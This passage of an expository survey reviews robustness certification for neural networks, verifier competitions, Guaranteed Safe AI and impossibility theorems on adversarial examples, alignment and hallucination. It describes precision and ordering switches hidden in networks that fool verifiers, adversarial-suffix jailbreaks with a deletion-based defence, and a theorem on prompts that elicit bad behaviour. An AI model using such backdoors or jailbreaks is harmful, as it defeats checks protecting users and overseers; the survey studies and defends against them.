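The two sides also disagreed about how well the approximation $nL_n+\lambda\ln n$ works with finite data. It becomes accurate as $n$ grows for a network of fixed size, but large networks often have more parameters than examples. A critic guessed that networks usually start to generalize correctly well before the $\lambda\ln n$ term outweighs the terms the approximation leaves out. The defender replied that the theory is mainly about the difference between the loss on a finite sample and its average, that physicists routinely use similar expansions successfully, and that only experiments can show when this one is accurate. The critic thought that theory could also settle some cases, and doubted that the estimator of $\lambda$ measures its true value.

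Replacing $w^4$ with $(cw)^4$ makes the flat valley $c$ times narrower without changing its learning coefficient. The flat valley then has more total weight than the other valley only when $n$ exceeds about $0.91\,c^4$, which is about 9,000 examples for $c=10$ and about 91 million for $c=100$. With less data, the valley with the higher learning coefficient has more weight. The critic guesses that real networks are often in this position, but nobody in the exchange had evidence that settled the question.

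The theory also averages the loss over a single data distribution. Two solutions that behave identically on that distribution have the same loss, even if they behave differently elsewhere. With enough data, the posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient, which is not necessarily the safer one.

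## Certified robustness and what the certificate covers

A generalization bound limits a network's average error, but an attacker needs only one input on which the network fails. An attacker who uses an ordinary image classifier's gradients can usually make it misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly, with changes too small for people to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an *adversarial example*.

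The most successful practical defence has been *adversarial training*, in which developers search for adversarial examples during training and add them to the training data. Many other defences looked good when their inventors tested them, but stronger attacks later broke most of them (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). The failure of one attack doesn't show that others will fail. Researchers therefore turned to certificates, which are proofs that a model's answer stays the same across a set of inputs, usually all those within some distance $\varepsilon$ of a given one. If the proof is correct and applies to the deployed model, no attack within that set can change the answer, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

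Programs that search for such proofs are called *verifiers*. A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true statement of the relevant kind.

### Interval bounds on two neurons

Suppose a classifier has one input $x$ and two neurons, and the score of its chosen class exceeds the score of the other class by the margin

$$m(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-0.25.$$

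The classifier's prediction stays the same as long as the margin $m$ is positive. At $x=1$ the margin is 0.75, and we want to certify the prediction for every input within 0.5 of that point.

*Interval bound propagation* takes the range of possible inputs and computes a range for each neuron's output, one layer at a time. Since $x$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the first neuron's output lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the second's between 0 and 0.5. The margin is therefore at least $0.5-0.5-0.25=-0.25$. This bound is negative, so it gives no certificate, even though the true minimum is 0.25, at $x=0.5$. The bound is too low because it combines the first neuron's output at $x=0.5$ with the second neuron's output at $x=1.5$, and no single input produces both. For this network, interval bounds certify distances below 0.375, half the true limit of 0.75.

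A complete verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into cases. If $x$ is at most 1, the second neuron is off, and the margin is at least $0.5-0-0.25=0.25$. If $x$ is at least 1, the first neuron's output is at least 1 and the second neuron's is at most 0.5, so the margin is again at least 0.25. The two cases together prove the property. But there can be up to $2^k$ cases when $k$ neurons might be on or off, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 such neurons. Practical tools compute bounds that are tighter than plain intervals and split only where those bounds are still too loose.

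Another approach is to train the network so that simple bounds become tight. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists a CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bounds that classifies 48.9 percent of ordinary test images correctly. It is both correct and certified on 35.3 percent when every pixel value may change by up to 8/255, or about 3 percent of its range. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer network with 57.2 percent ordinary accuracy but almost the same certified accuracy, 35.5 percent. Better training has evidently reduced the loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with certification at this distance, but has not certified many more images.

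A certificate that takes less computation uses a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If $m(x)>L\varepsilon$, no input within $\varepsilon$ can change the answer. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out, once $L$ is known, checking an input takes only one pass through the network. One way to bound $L$ is to multiply the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a difference between inputs. In the example each layer has a factor of $\sqrt2$, so $L\le2$ and the certificate reaches $0.75/2=0.375$, the same as with intervals, although the true constant is 1. An excess factor of $\sqrt2$ in each of 20 layers would shrink the certified distance about a thousandfold, so researchers design layers that never stretch differences. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters.

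### Randomized smoothing

In 2019 neither complete verifiers nor layer-by-layer bounds worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. *Randomized smoothing* avoids analysing the network. It takes any classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, that adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input and returns the class that $f$ chooses most often. Lecuyer and colleagues had used this method to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet, and Cohen and colleagues proved the best possible guarantee for it. If $f$ returns the top class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within the distance

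$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, $R=0.25\times(2.33+2.33)=1.16$.

The proof uses the worst classifier that fits these probabilities. Moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the 1 percent of copies that $f$ gets wrong all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the move. That boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 1.16. Once the image has moved that far, half the copies are over the boundary and the majority can change. Since $f$ could be this worst-case classifier, no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about $f$.

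Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples. Suppose all 100,000 noisy copies get the same class. We can then conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that $p_A^{100{,}000}\ge0.001$, or $p_A\ge0.99993$. This gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$, the largest that 100,000 samples can certify at that confidence. A million samples would raise the maximum only to about $4.35\sigma$. To certify a large radius, a developer has to add more noise, which destroys information. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, ordinary accuracy was 67 percent with $\sigma=0.25$ and 44 percent with $\sigma=1$.

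Their certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49 percent at radius 0.5, 37 percent at radius 1, 19 percent at radius 2 and 12 percent at radius 3. Random guessing would give 0.1 percent. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues reached 71 percent at radius 0.5 by using a diffusion model (a kind of network used to generate images) to remove the noise before classifying.

The original randomized smoothing theorem requires the same amount of noise for every image, although some images tolerate much more than others. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved that the amount may vary between images as long as it is constant within the certified distance of each one. A second smoothed network chooses the amount and certifies that the choice stays constant, and the two networks' chances of error add up. On ImageNet they report gains of 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 percent at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5.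 Networks with built-in Lipschitz constants have also improved, and Hu and colleagues report up to 8 percent better certified accuracy than earlier ones at radius 1.

As with the PAC-Bayes bounds, the guarantee applies to an altered model, $g$, and not to the original network $f$. A developer who wants the protection must therefore deploy $g$, which requires running $f$ many times on every input. Certificates can also be wrong by chance. At 99.9 percent confidence, the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 images is at most ten.

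### The reach of complete verifiers

Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values.

Network size is a poor guide to difficulty, however. The same tool solved only 38 of 60 problems about much smaller networks that had been trained to be certifiable. Kaulen, who proposed these problems, had deliberately included many hard ones. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5 percent of the full collection of 60,000, and on 14 percent of the problems for one network. The number of neurons that can switch on or off within the set of inputs probably matters more than size, since each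 of them may require another split.

The competition also shows how hard it is to check a verifier. One benchmark uses two tiny vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT may use a better method, but the benchmark's proposers had removed the cases where attacks succeed, so the benchmark would rarely expose a tool that declared everything safe. On two other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect. Even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

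Vibecheck, the tool that came second, gave no incorrect answers. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and it solved 3,108 problems to the winner's 3,164. The lack of errors is good evidence that the program is sound, but not proof. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Distance and human judgement

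A certificate is useful only if it covers the changes we want the model to ignore. The usual distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. Cohen and colleagues explain that a distance of 1 allows one value to change across its whole range, or a thousand values to change by 8 steps out of 255 each.

The certificate covers only very small changes in overall brightness. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so brightening the whole picture by 1 percent of the pixel range moves it a distance of $0.01\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx3.9$. Few people would notice this change, but it exceeds even the largest radius in the 2019 results. At radius 0.5, the certificate covers a uniform brightening of only 0.13 percent, about a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

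The set of allowed changes can also be too large. Researchers have certified handwritten-digit classifiers against changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker can then fade the white strokes to 0.6 and draw new strokes at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that small changes within such limits could turn an image into a different digit, according to human labellers. The certified models provably kept their original answer, so they were wrong.

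Both problems come from using one distance for every image and every kind of change. Some changes that matter can be described more directly. One competition benchmark uses a generative network to produce sheared versions of a digit, and the verifier checks the classifier on everything that network can produce within a range. Another covers camera movements in a room, but they are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

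### Real arithmetic and deployed code

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round after nearly every operation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), by Jia and Rinard, showed that rounding can produce adversarial examples for networks that a verifier has certified as robust.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this gap to hide a switch in a digit classifier. In exact arithmetic, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ is 1. In the common 32-bit format, numbers just above $2^{24}$ are 2 apart, so $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$ and the result is 0. They added a neuron that computes this expression and connected it so that a result of 0 corrupts the classifier's output. The classifier's accuracy was 98.11 percent in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit.

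The order of addition can also serve as a switch. If a computer using 32-bit floating-point arithmetic adds 512 ones, then adds $2^{24}$ and subtracts it again, the result is 512. If it starts with $2^{24}$, rounding discards each 1 as it is added, and subtracting $2^{24}$ leaves 0. The order depends on the software library, the chip, and how many inputs the computer processes together. One of the sabotaged networks scored 0.11 percent on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time and 98.11 percent when it received them in batches of ten.

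Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All of them detected the easiest of the order-based switches but missed the hardest one and the precision switch. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still be analysing a different computation from the one that runs. Szász and colleagues prove that standard bounds are safe if the verifier follows the exact order of operations used in deployment, but in many deployments that order varies unpredictably.

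These networks were sabotaged, so the results don't show how much rounding matters for ordinary ones. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined three ordinary image classifiers and a formally verified certifier that computes without rounding. False certificates existed, but only at distances between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. At the distances people normally use, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

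Murray then added a million to the output of every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes most of the fine detail in the outputs. The altered network still classified 98.33 percent of test images correctly, compared with 98.40 percent before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 model made at least 7.9 percent of its certificates false.

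So a developer who trained the network can probably ignore rounding at ordinary distances, but someone who received the weights from a stranger cannot. For fully connected networks, Murray also provides a new certifier that calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the set and requires that much extra margin. It rejected every false certificate Murray had found and takes milliseconds per input. The underlying theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python implementation does not.

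Rounding is one of several ways the verified version of a network can differ from the deployed one. *TorchLean* (2026) notes that the same network may exist as a PyTorch program, an exported file and a compiler's internal version, and that a proof about one may not apply to another. The standard exchange format doesn't record enough detail to determine whether it does, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), so some researchers verify the network's C code instead. The competition's organisers now evaluate every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that this makes the results of borderline cases reproducible but doesn't make them hold on every machine.

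Smoothing is less exposed to this problem because its theorem allows $f$ to be any function, even a random one. The theorem therefore covers the network as it runs, including rounding. But it still assumes perfectly Gaussian noise, which computers can only approximate.

### Inputs outside the certified set

A certificate for one photograph does not cover the next one. Published figures for certified accuracy are averages over a test set, so they apply to new inputs only under the i.i.d. assumption. A developer can avoid relying on that assumption by certifying each input as it arrives. This is practical with a Lipschitz constant, and the system can refuse to act on any input that has no certificate.

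The certificate shows that inputs near the one received would get the same answer, but not that the answer is right. If an attacker can submit any picture and finds one that the network misclassifies by a wide margin, the network will certify its wrong answer. The guarantee helps only if the attacker starts from an input the network gets right and can't move it further than $\varepsilon$. It therefore applies to someone who can slightly disturb a camera signal, but not to someone who chooses the whole input, such as a person typing a message to a chatbot.

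Certificates work best when the designers can describe every input the system may receive. The oldest benchmark in the competition, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so a property can cover a region of possible encounters instead of the neighbourhood of one example. In early work some of these properties took days to check, and a few checks never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

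Certification has made the most practical progress on small control networks of this kind. Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier, contributed three networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last, because aviation authorities require strong evidence before they approve such software. Seven tools settled all 62 problems about them, and 17 of the properties were false. Finding these failures is useful because a counterexample gives developers a specific input to examine. More than a third of the problems that α,β-CROWN solved in the main competition ended with a counterexample.

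For large models, the main change is that researchers no longer accept a defence as robust just because it survives the attacks its designers thought of. But VGG16, the largest network in the competition, dates from 2014, and the 18 properties proved for it concern individual photographs.

### Language models

Certification is harder for text because there is no natural definition of a small distance between sentences. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. If each of 20 words has ten acceptable substitutes, there are $10^{20}$ versions to check. Attention is another obstacle. *Lipschitz Thinking* states that ordinary networks have a Lipschitz constant, and attention is the only standard layer it lists as an exception.

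The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, shows what verifiers can do at present. It covers two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and recognising risky medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons uses them to make the decision. For each sentence, the benchmark defines the smallest box that contains the numerical versions of many generated rewordings. The verifier has to show that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

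The two best tools settled all 1,080 boxes, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. These proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model that produces its input numbers. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proposers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems, which seems sensible.

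Filters can also have a simpler kind of certificate. Attackers can sometimes get a language model to answer a harmful request by adding a string of nonsense to the end. In 2023 Kumar and colleagues proposed deleting tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time and running a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. The system refuses if the filter flags any of them. With up to 20 deletions, the filter checks 21 versions. If the nonsense is at most 20 tokens long, one of those versions is the original request, so the system catches the attack whenever the filter would have flagged that request alone.

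This argument needs no analysis of the language model, so it applies to models of any size. But the guarantee covers only a narrow set of attacks. If the attacker may insert three tokens anywhere in a prompt of 100 tokens, there are more than 160,000 versions to check. If the attacker rewords the request so that the filter no longer recognises it, there is no guarantee.

A certificate that a language model's answer stays the same would not show that the answer is safe. Proving safety requires a definition of "safe" that a program can check, and nobody has such a definition for deception or for helping with a crime.

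### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a much more ambitious use of proof. A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This guarantee may be a proof or something weaker. The specification can refer to consequences such as a collision instead of distances between inputs, which addresses the problem of sets chosen for mathematical convenience.

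Small examples already exist, such as a competition benchmark that tests whether a neural network will keep a simulated drone stable. The drone's physics is the world model, and stability is the specification. The two best tools settled all 80 problems. But the physics is itself a small neural network, trained to imitate a drone that moves in two dimensions. The proof establishes stability for that imitation, and a real drone may behave differently.

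Andrew Dickson objected to the whole programme on the grounds that a proof concerns symbols and cannot establish that they describe the physical world correctly. A guarantee about an AI system in the world is therefore only as good as the world model it relies on, and nobody can prove that model correct. The problem gets harder as specifications become more ambitious, since a model that could rule out an AI-assisted pandemic, for example, would have to cover biology and human behaviour.

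Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that a world model need not be complete, since the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate, and they recommend that it overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second must stop. A model that assumes one exact braking rate will almost certainly be wrong. A cautious model might assume only that the brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. If that assumption holds, the stopping distance is at most $20^2/(2\times5)=40$ metres.

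The cautious model relies on a weaker claim about the brakes, which is much easier to test than a precise one but still needs evidence. On ice the car might slow by only 1 metre per second every second, and would then need 200 metres to stop. A sensor could detect that the assumption no longer holds, and the car could slow down in advance. This is a good answer to Dickson for machines whose physics engineers understand and can monitor. It is much weaker for an AI system that talks to people, because nobody knows of a comparable limit on how people will respond.

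In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding work on this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed. Its proposed applications included electricity grids, where operators know the equations well and can measure most of the relevant quantities. Verifiers have made some progress on grids. In one competition benchmark, they check whether networks of up to 680,000 parameters that predict how to run a grid stay within limits on power and voltage. The winning tool settled 68 of the 69 problems. The benchmark's proposers acknowledge that the variations in demand they test do not exactly match physical laws.

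## Theorems that failure cannot be avoided

Whereas a certificate proves that one model cannot fail on certain inputs, an impossibility theorem proves that some failures cannot be avoided. People have used impossibility theorems to argue that adversarial examples, harmful outputs and invented facts cannot be eliminated. These theorems can apply directly to trained networks, but each covers only the systems and data that meet its assumptions, and some would hold even if failures were too rare for anyone to ever see.

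### Accuracy against robustness

Adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no classifier can avoid such a trade-off. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The main feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p=0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where we can take $\eta=3/\sqrt d$.

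With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ is 0.03, so each one alone is almost useless. But their average has mean $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99 percent of the time. An attacker who changes every feature by up to 0.06 can shift that mean to $-0.03y$. The same change hardly affects the main feature, which is always 1 or $-1$.

Call a classifier's accuracy under this attack its robust accuracy. The theorem is that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

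$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta=19\,\delta.$$

The proof uses the fact that, after the attack, an example whose main feature is right looks exactly like an unattacked example of the other class whose main feature is wrong. A classifier that gets the second kind right must therefore get the first kind wrong. If its ordinary accuracy is 99 percent, it errs on 1 percent of examples. Even if all those errors fall among the 5 percent with a wrong main feature, it errs on only a fifth of them. It can then withstand the attack on only a fifth of the 95 percent with a right main feature, or $0.2\times0.95 = 19$ percent of all examples. A classifier with 96 percent accuracy can reach up to 76 percent under attack. One that uses only the main feature scores 95 percent with or without the attack.

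This limit holds for every classifier, even with unlimited training data, but only for this distribution of data. Tsipras and colleagues wrote only that the trade-off "may" be inevitable elsewhere. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust, which seemed to support this. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, write that earlier researchers had gone on to claim that the trade-off may be inevitable for many classification tasks. To support that claim with the theorem, someone would also have to show that real images resemble the constructed data.

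### Concentration in high dimensions

Another argument requires only a large number of dimensions, not weak features. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied the task of distinguishing points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. Nagarajan and Kolter later used similar data.

Each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{500}\approx0.045$, so nearly every point lies close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. Suppose a classifier gets 1 percent of the inner sphere wrong, and all its errors fill a cap around the north pole. This cap starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10. A typical point is therefore about 0.10 from an error, while two random points are usually about 1.4 apart.

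The cap is the best case, since errors spread out in any other shape are closer to the average point. For an error rate $\mu$ in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles this distance, to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to the limit. Another network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet a search guided by its gradients found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

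The theorem doesn't imply that errors must exist. With enough data, a network with quadratic neurons, which suit spheres, learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. The limit also seems to matter much less for real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1 percent of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random image. An ordinary convolutional network with a slightly lower error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So a limit that depended only on the error rate would allow average distances about five times larger.

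Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within distance $\varepsilon$ of an adversarial example, with probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

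Here $U$ is the highest density of the class, relative to a uniform spread over all possible images. For random static, $U=1$, and at $\varepsilon=1$ the probability is 99.97 percent. But photographs are not spread uniformly. If a class fills only half of each pixel's range, then $U=2^n$ for $n$ pixels, and the formula guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ reaches about $0.33\sqrt n$. That is a large change, equivalent to changing every pixel by a third of its range. Real classes are probably far more concentrated than this.

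Shafahi and colleagues proved that higher resolution does not by itself make pictures easier to attack, although the theorem might suggest that it does. Doubling a digit's width and height by repeating pixels doubles both the length of the image vector and the distance needed to fool every possible classifier. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 pictures, which have three colour values per pixel, were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with about the same number of input values. They attribute this partly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

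They concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed". The answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such theorems as a warning about geometry and says they probably do not explain practical adversarial examples by themselves. The theorem also does not cover a classifier that can decline to label an image, though an attacker could still make it decline.

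### The distance between image classes

Yang and colleagues measured how far apart real classes are. The table shows the largest change researchers usually allow an attacker to make to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the smallest distance, measured the same way, between two images of different classes.

| Dataset | Usual attack | Closest training images | Closest test and training images |
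|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For the last two datasets, they set aside a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

If all possible members of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be accurate and withstand any change smaller than $r$ by assigning each picture to the class with the nearest member. A picture that has moved less than $r$ is still within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other. In every row of the table, the distance between classes is more than twice the size of the usual attack. The data that Tsipras and colleagues constructed don't meet this condition because the classes' Gaussian features overlap.

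The trade-off is therefore not inevitable for these images at these attack sizes. But the theorem proves only that a suitable classifier exists, and building the one it describes would require knowing every possible member of each class. The separation in the table is also a fairly weak property. Two photographs nearly always differ a great deal in at least one pixel, even if both show cats, so the classes can be far apart and still be hard to learn.

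The experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network correctly classified 93.8 percent of test images, but none under attack. An adversarially trained network scored 83.5 percent, and 43.5 percent under attack. It scored about 93 percent under attack on its training images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new ones. Adding dropout to a related training method raised accuracy under attack from 48.6 to 52.3 percent without lowering ordinary accuracy. At least part of the trade-off therefore comes from how people train networks, but these results do not show that better training would remove all of it.

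### Language models as mixtures

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about eliciting bad behaviour. They write the probability that a model gives to any text as a mixture,

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+,$$

where $P_-$ is a badly behaved part, $P_+$ is a well-behaved part, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before the model has read anything. Each sentence gets a behaviour score from $-1$ to $1$. The theorem assumes that the bad part's average score stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after every prompt. It also assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable, which means that each further sentence typical of $P_-$ is more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, by a factor whose logarithm averages more than $\beta$.

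Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the whole model's average score to within $\epsilon$ of $\gamma$, and its length in sentences is at most

$$\frac1\beta\left(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\epsilon+\ln4\right).$$

This happens because a mixture shifts weight toward whichever component better predicts the text so far. Suppose the bad part starts with a weight of one in a billion and $\beta$ is 5. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by about 148, so the odds are about 1 to 2 after four sentences and 72 to 1 after five. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length could in theory protect well-aligned models. But if training reduced the initial weight to one in a billion billion, the guaranteed length would grow by only about four sentences.

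"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" summarizes its result as covering any behaviour that the model has a "finite probability" of showing. The theorem also assumes that the model is a mixture containing a bad component that has fixed weight and keeps misbehaving. A model that writes a bad sentence one time in a million, at random, whatever came before, has no such component. Its bad behaviour has a nonzero probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. Real language models, unlike this model, depend heavily on context, but the example shows that the conclusion depends on the mixture assumption and does not follow from nonzero probability alone.

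The assumption has some experimental support. Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B chat on traits such as agreeableness. Because nobody can extract the true parts of a model, they used a copy fine-tuned to show the bad behaviour as a stand-in for $P_-$. As the context grew, the original model's outputs approached the stand-in's. A fit to the formula predicted a change after about three sentences, and the model's behaviour deteriorated at around that length. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. From their estimates, Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish, which would partly offset the benefit.

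These results concern one family of models and a stand-in behaviour, so they don't establish that a newer model is such a mixture for a more dangerous behaviour. The theorem also covers only a model with fixed weights whose answer reaches the user. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers changes little, since with $\beta=5$ it adds less than two sentences to the prompt length at which failure is guaranteed. But the theorem doesn't cover a separate filter that can withhold every answer. Wolf and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that a prompt or conversation can reverse "any realistic alignment process" on a model with fixed weights.

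The theorem does not give a failure rate for ordinary users, who may never write anything like the required prompt. It is more relevant to attackers, and is a good reason not to treat rare misbehaviour in ordinary tests as evidence of security against them.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses similar language for a different kind of limit, the best result any training method can achieve with a given base model and measure of reward.

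### A ground truth that contradicts every model

*Hallucination* usually means a language model's plausible but false statements. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define it as any difference between a model's answers and a ground truth function $f$, which gives the one correct answer to every input. Their proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. They list the models as $h_0,h_1,h_2,\dots$ and all possible inputs as $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$, and define $f(s_i)$ as an answer that none of the models $h_0,\dots,h_i$ gives to $s_i$. Model $h_k$ is then wrong on $s_k$ and every later input, so every model in the list hallucinates infinitely often.

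The proof is correct, but it defines the true answers, $f$, to differ from the models' answers. If $s_0$ is the question "What is the capital of France?" and $h_0$ answers "Paris", then the correct answer according to $f$ is something other than Paris. The theorem shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but it leaves open whether a model could be right about ours.

Xu and colleagues apply their theorem to the real world by arguing that their formal world is part of it. They also list real tasks that some or all models must fail at. For example, no program can decide every question of logical entailment, and no model can quickly write out all the strings of $n$ letters, because even a two-letter alphabet gives $2^n$ of them. These limits are real, like the limits from circuit complexity, but they apply to every computer program and have little to do with why a chatbot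 invents a court case. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not explain errors on problems within a model's computational reach. They also note that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they exempt models that look up external knowledge.

They present a much stronger practical conclusion as a direct corollary, that language models without external aids cannot make any safety-critical decision automatically. This doesn't follow, because the theorem allows a model to be right on every input that a particular safety system will ever receive. If input length has a fixed limit, there are only finitely many inputs, and a large enough table could hold the right answer to each. There may be good reasons to keep language models away from such decisions, but those reasons have to come from measured error rates.

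Other papers drew further conclusions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers that the goal should be to manage hallucination rather than eliminate it. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the diagonal argument to probabilistic models by making each model's most probable answer wrong on some input. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from infinitely many errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wikipedia cited such results as fundamental limitations, and that a journalist cited them as grounds for writing that hallucinations "can't be stopped".

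A model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still rarely make an error in use, so "pervasive" is the wrong word for such failures. Suppose users send input $s_0$ half the time, $s_1$ a quarter of the time, $s_2$ an eighth, and so on. If a model is wrong only on $s_{20}$ and every later input, it is wrong on infinitely many inputs, but users see an error about once in a million inputs.

Suzuki and colleagues turned this observation into a counter-theorem. For any ground truth and any fixed distribution of inputs, a certain training method makes the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, given enough correct examples. The method memorizes its examples, which works because very long inputs are rare under any fixed distribution and, with enough data, nearly every short input appears in training.

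With 27 characters and inputs of up to 20 characters, the formula requires more than $10^{30}$ examples, far more than anyone could collect. Suzuki and colleagues show that little improvement is possible without assumptions about language, and they do not propose the method for practical use. Their theorem is no reason to expect a low error rate from a real model. But it shows that the diagonal argument does not imply frequent errors, since both theorems hold at once. It also assumes that future inputs come from the training distribution, so its guarantee does not apply when someone searches for the rare inputs on which a model fails.

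### A statistical lower bound on errors

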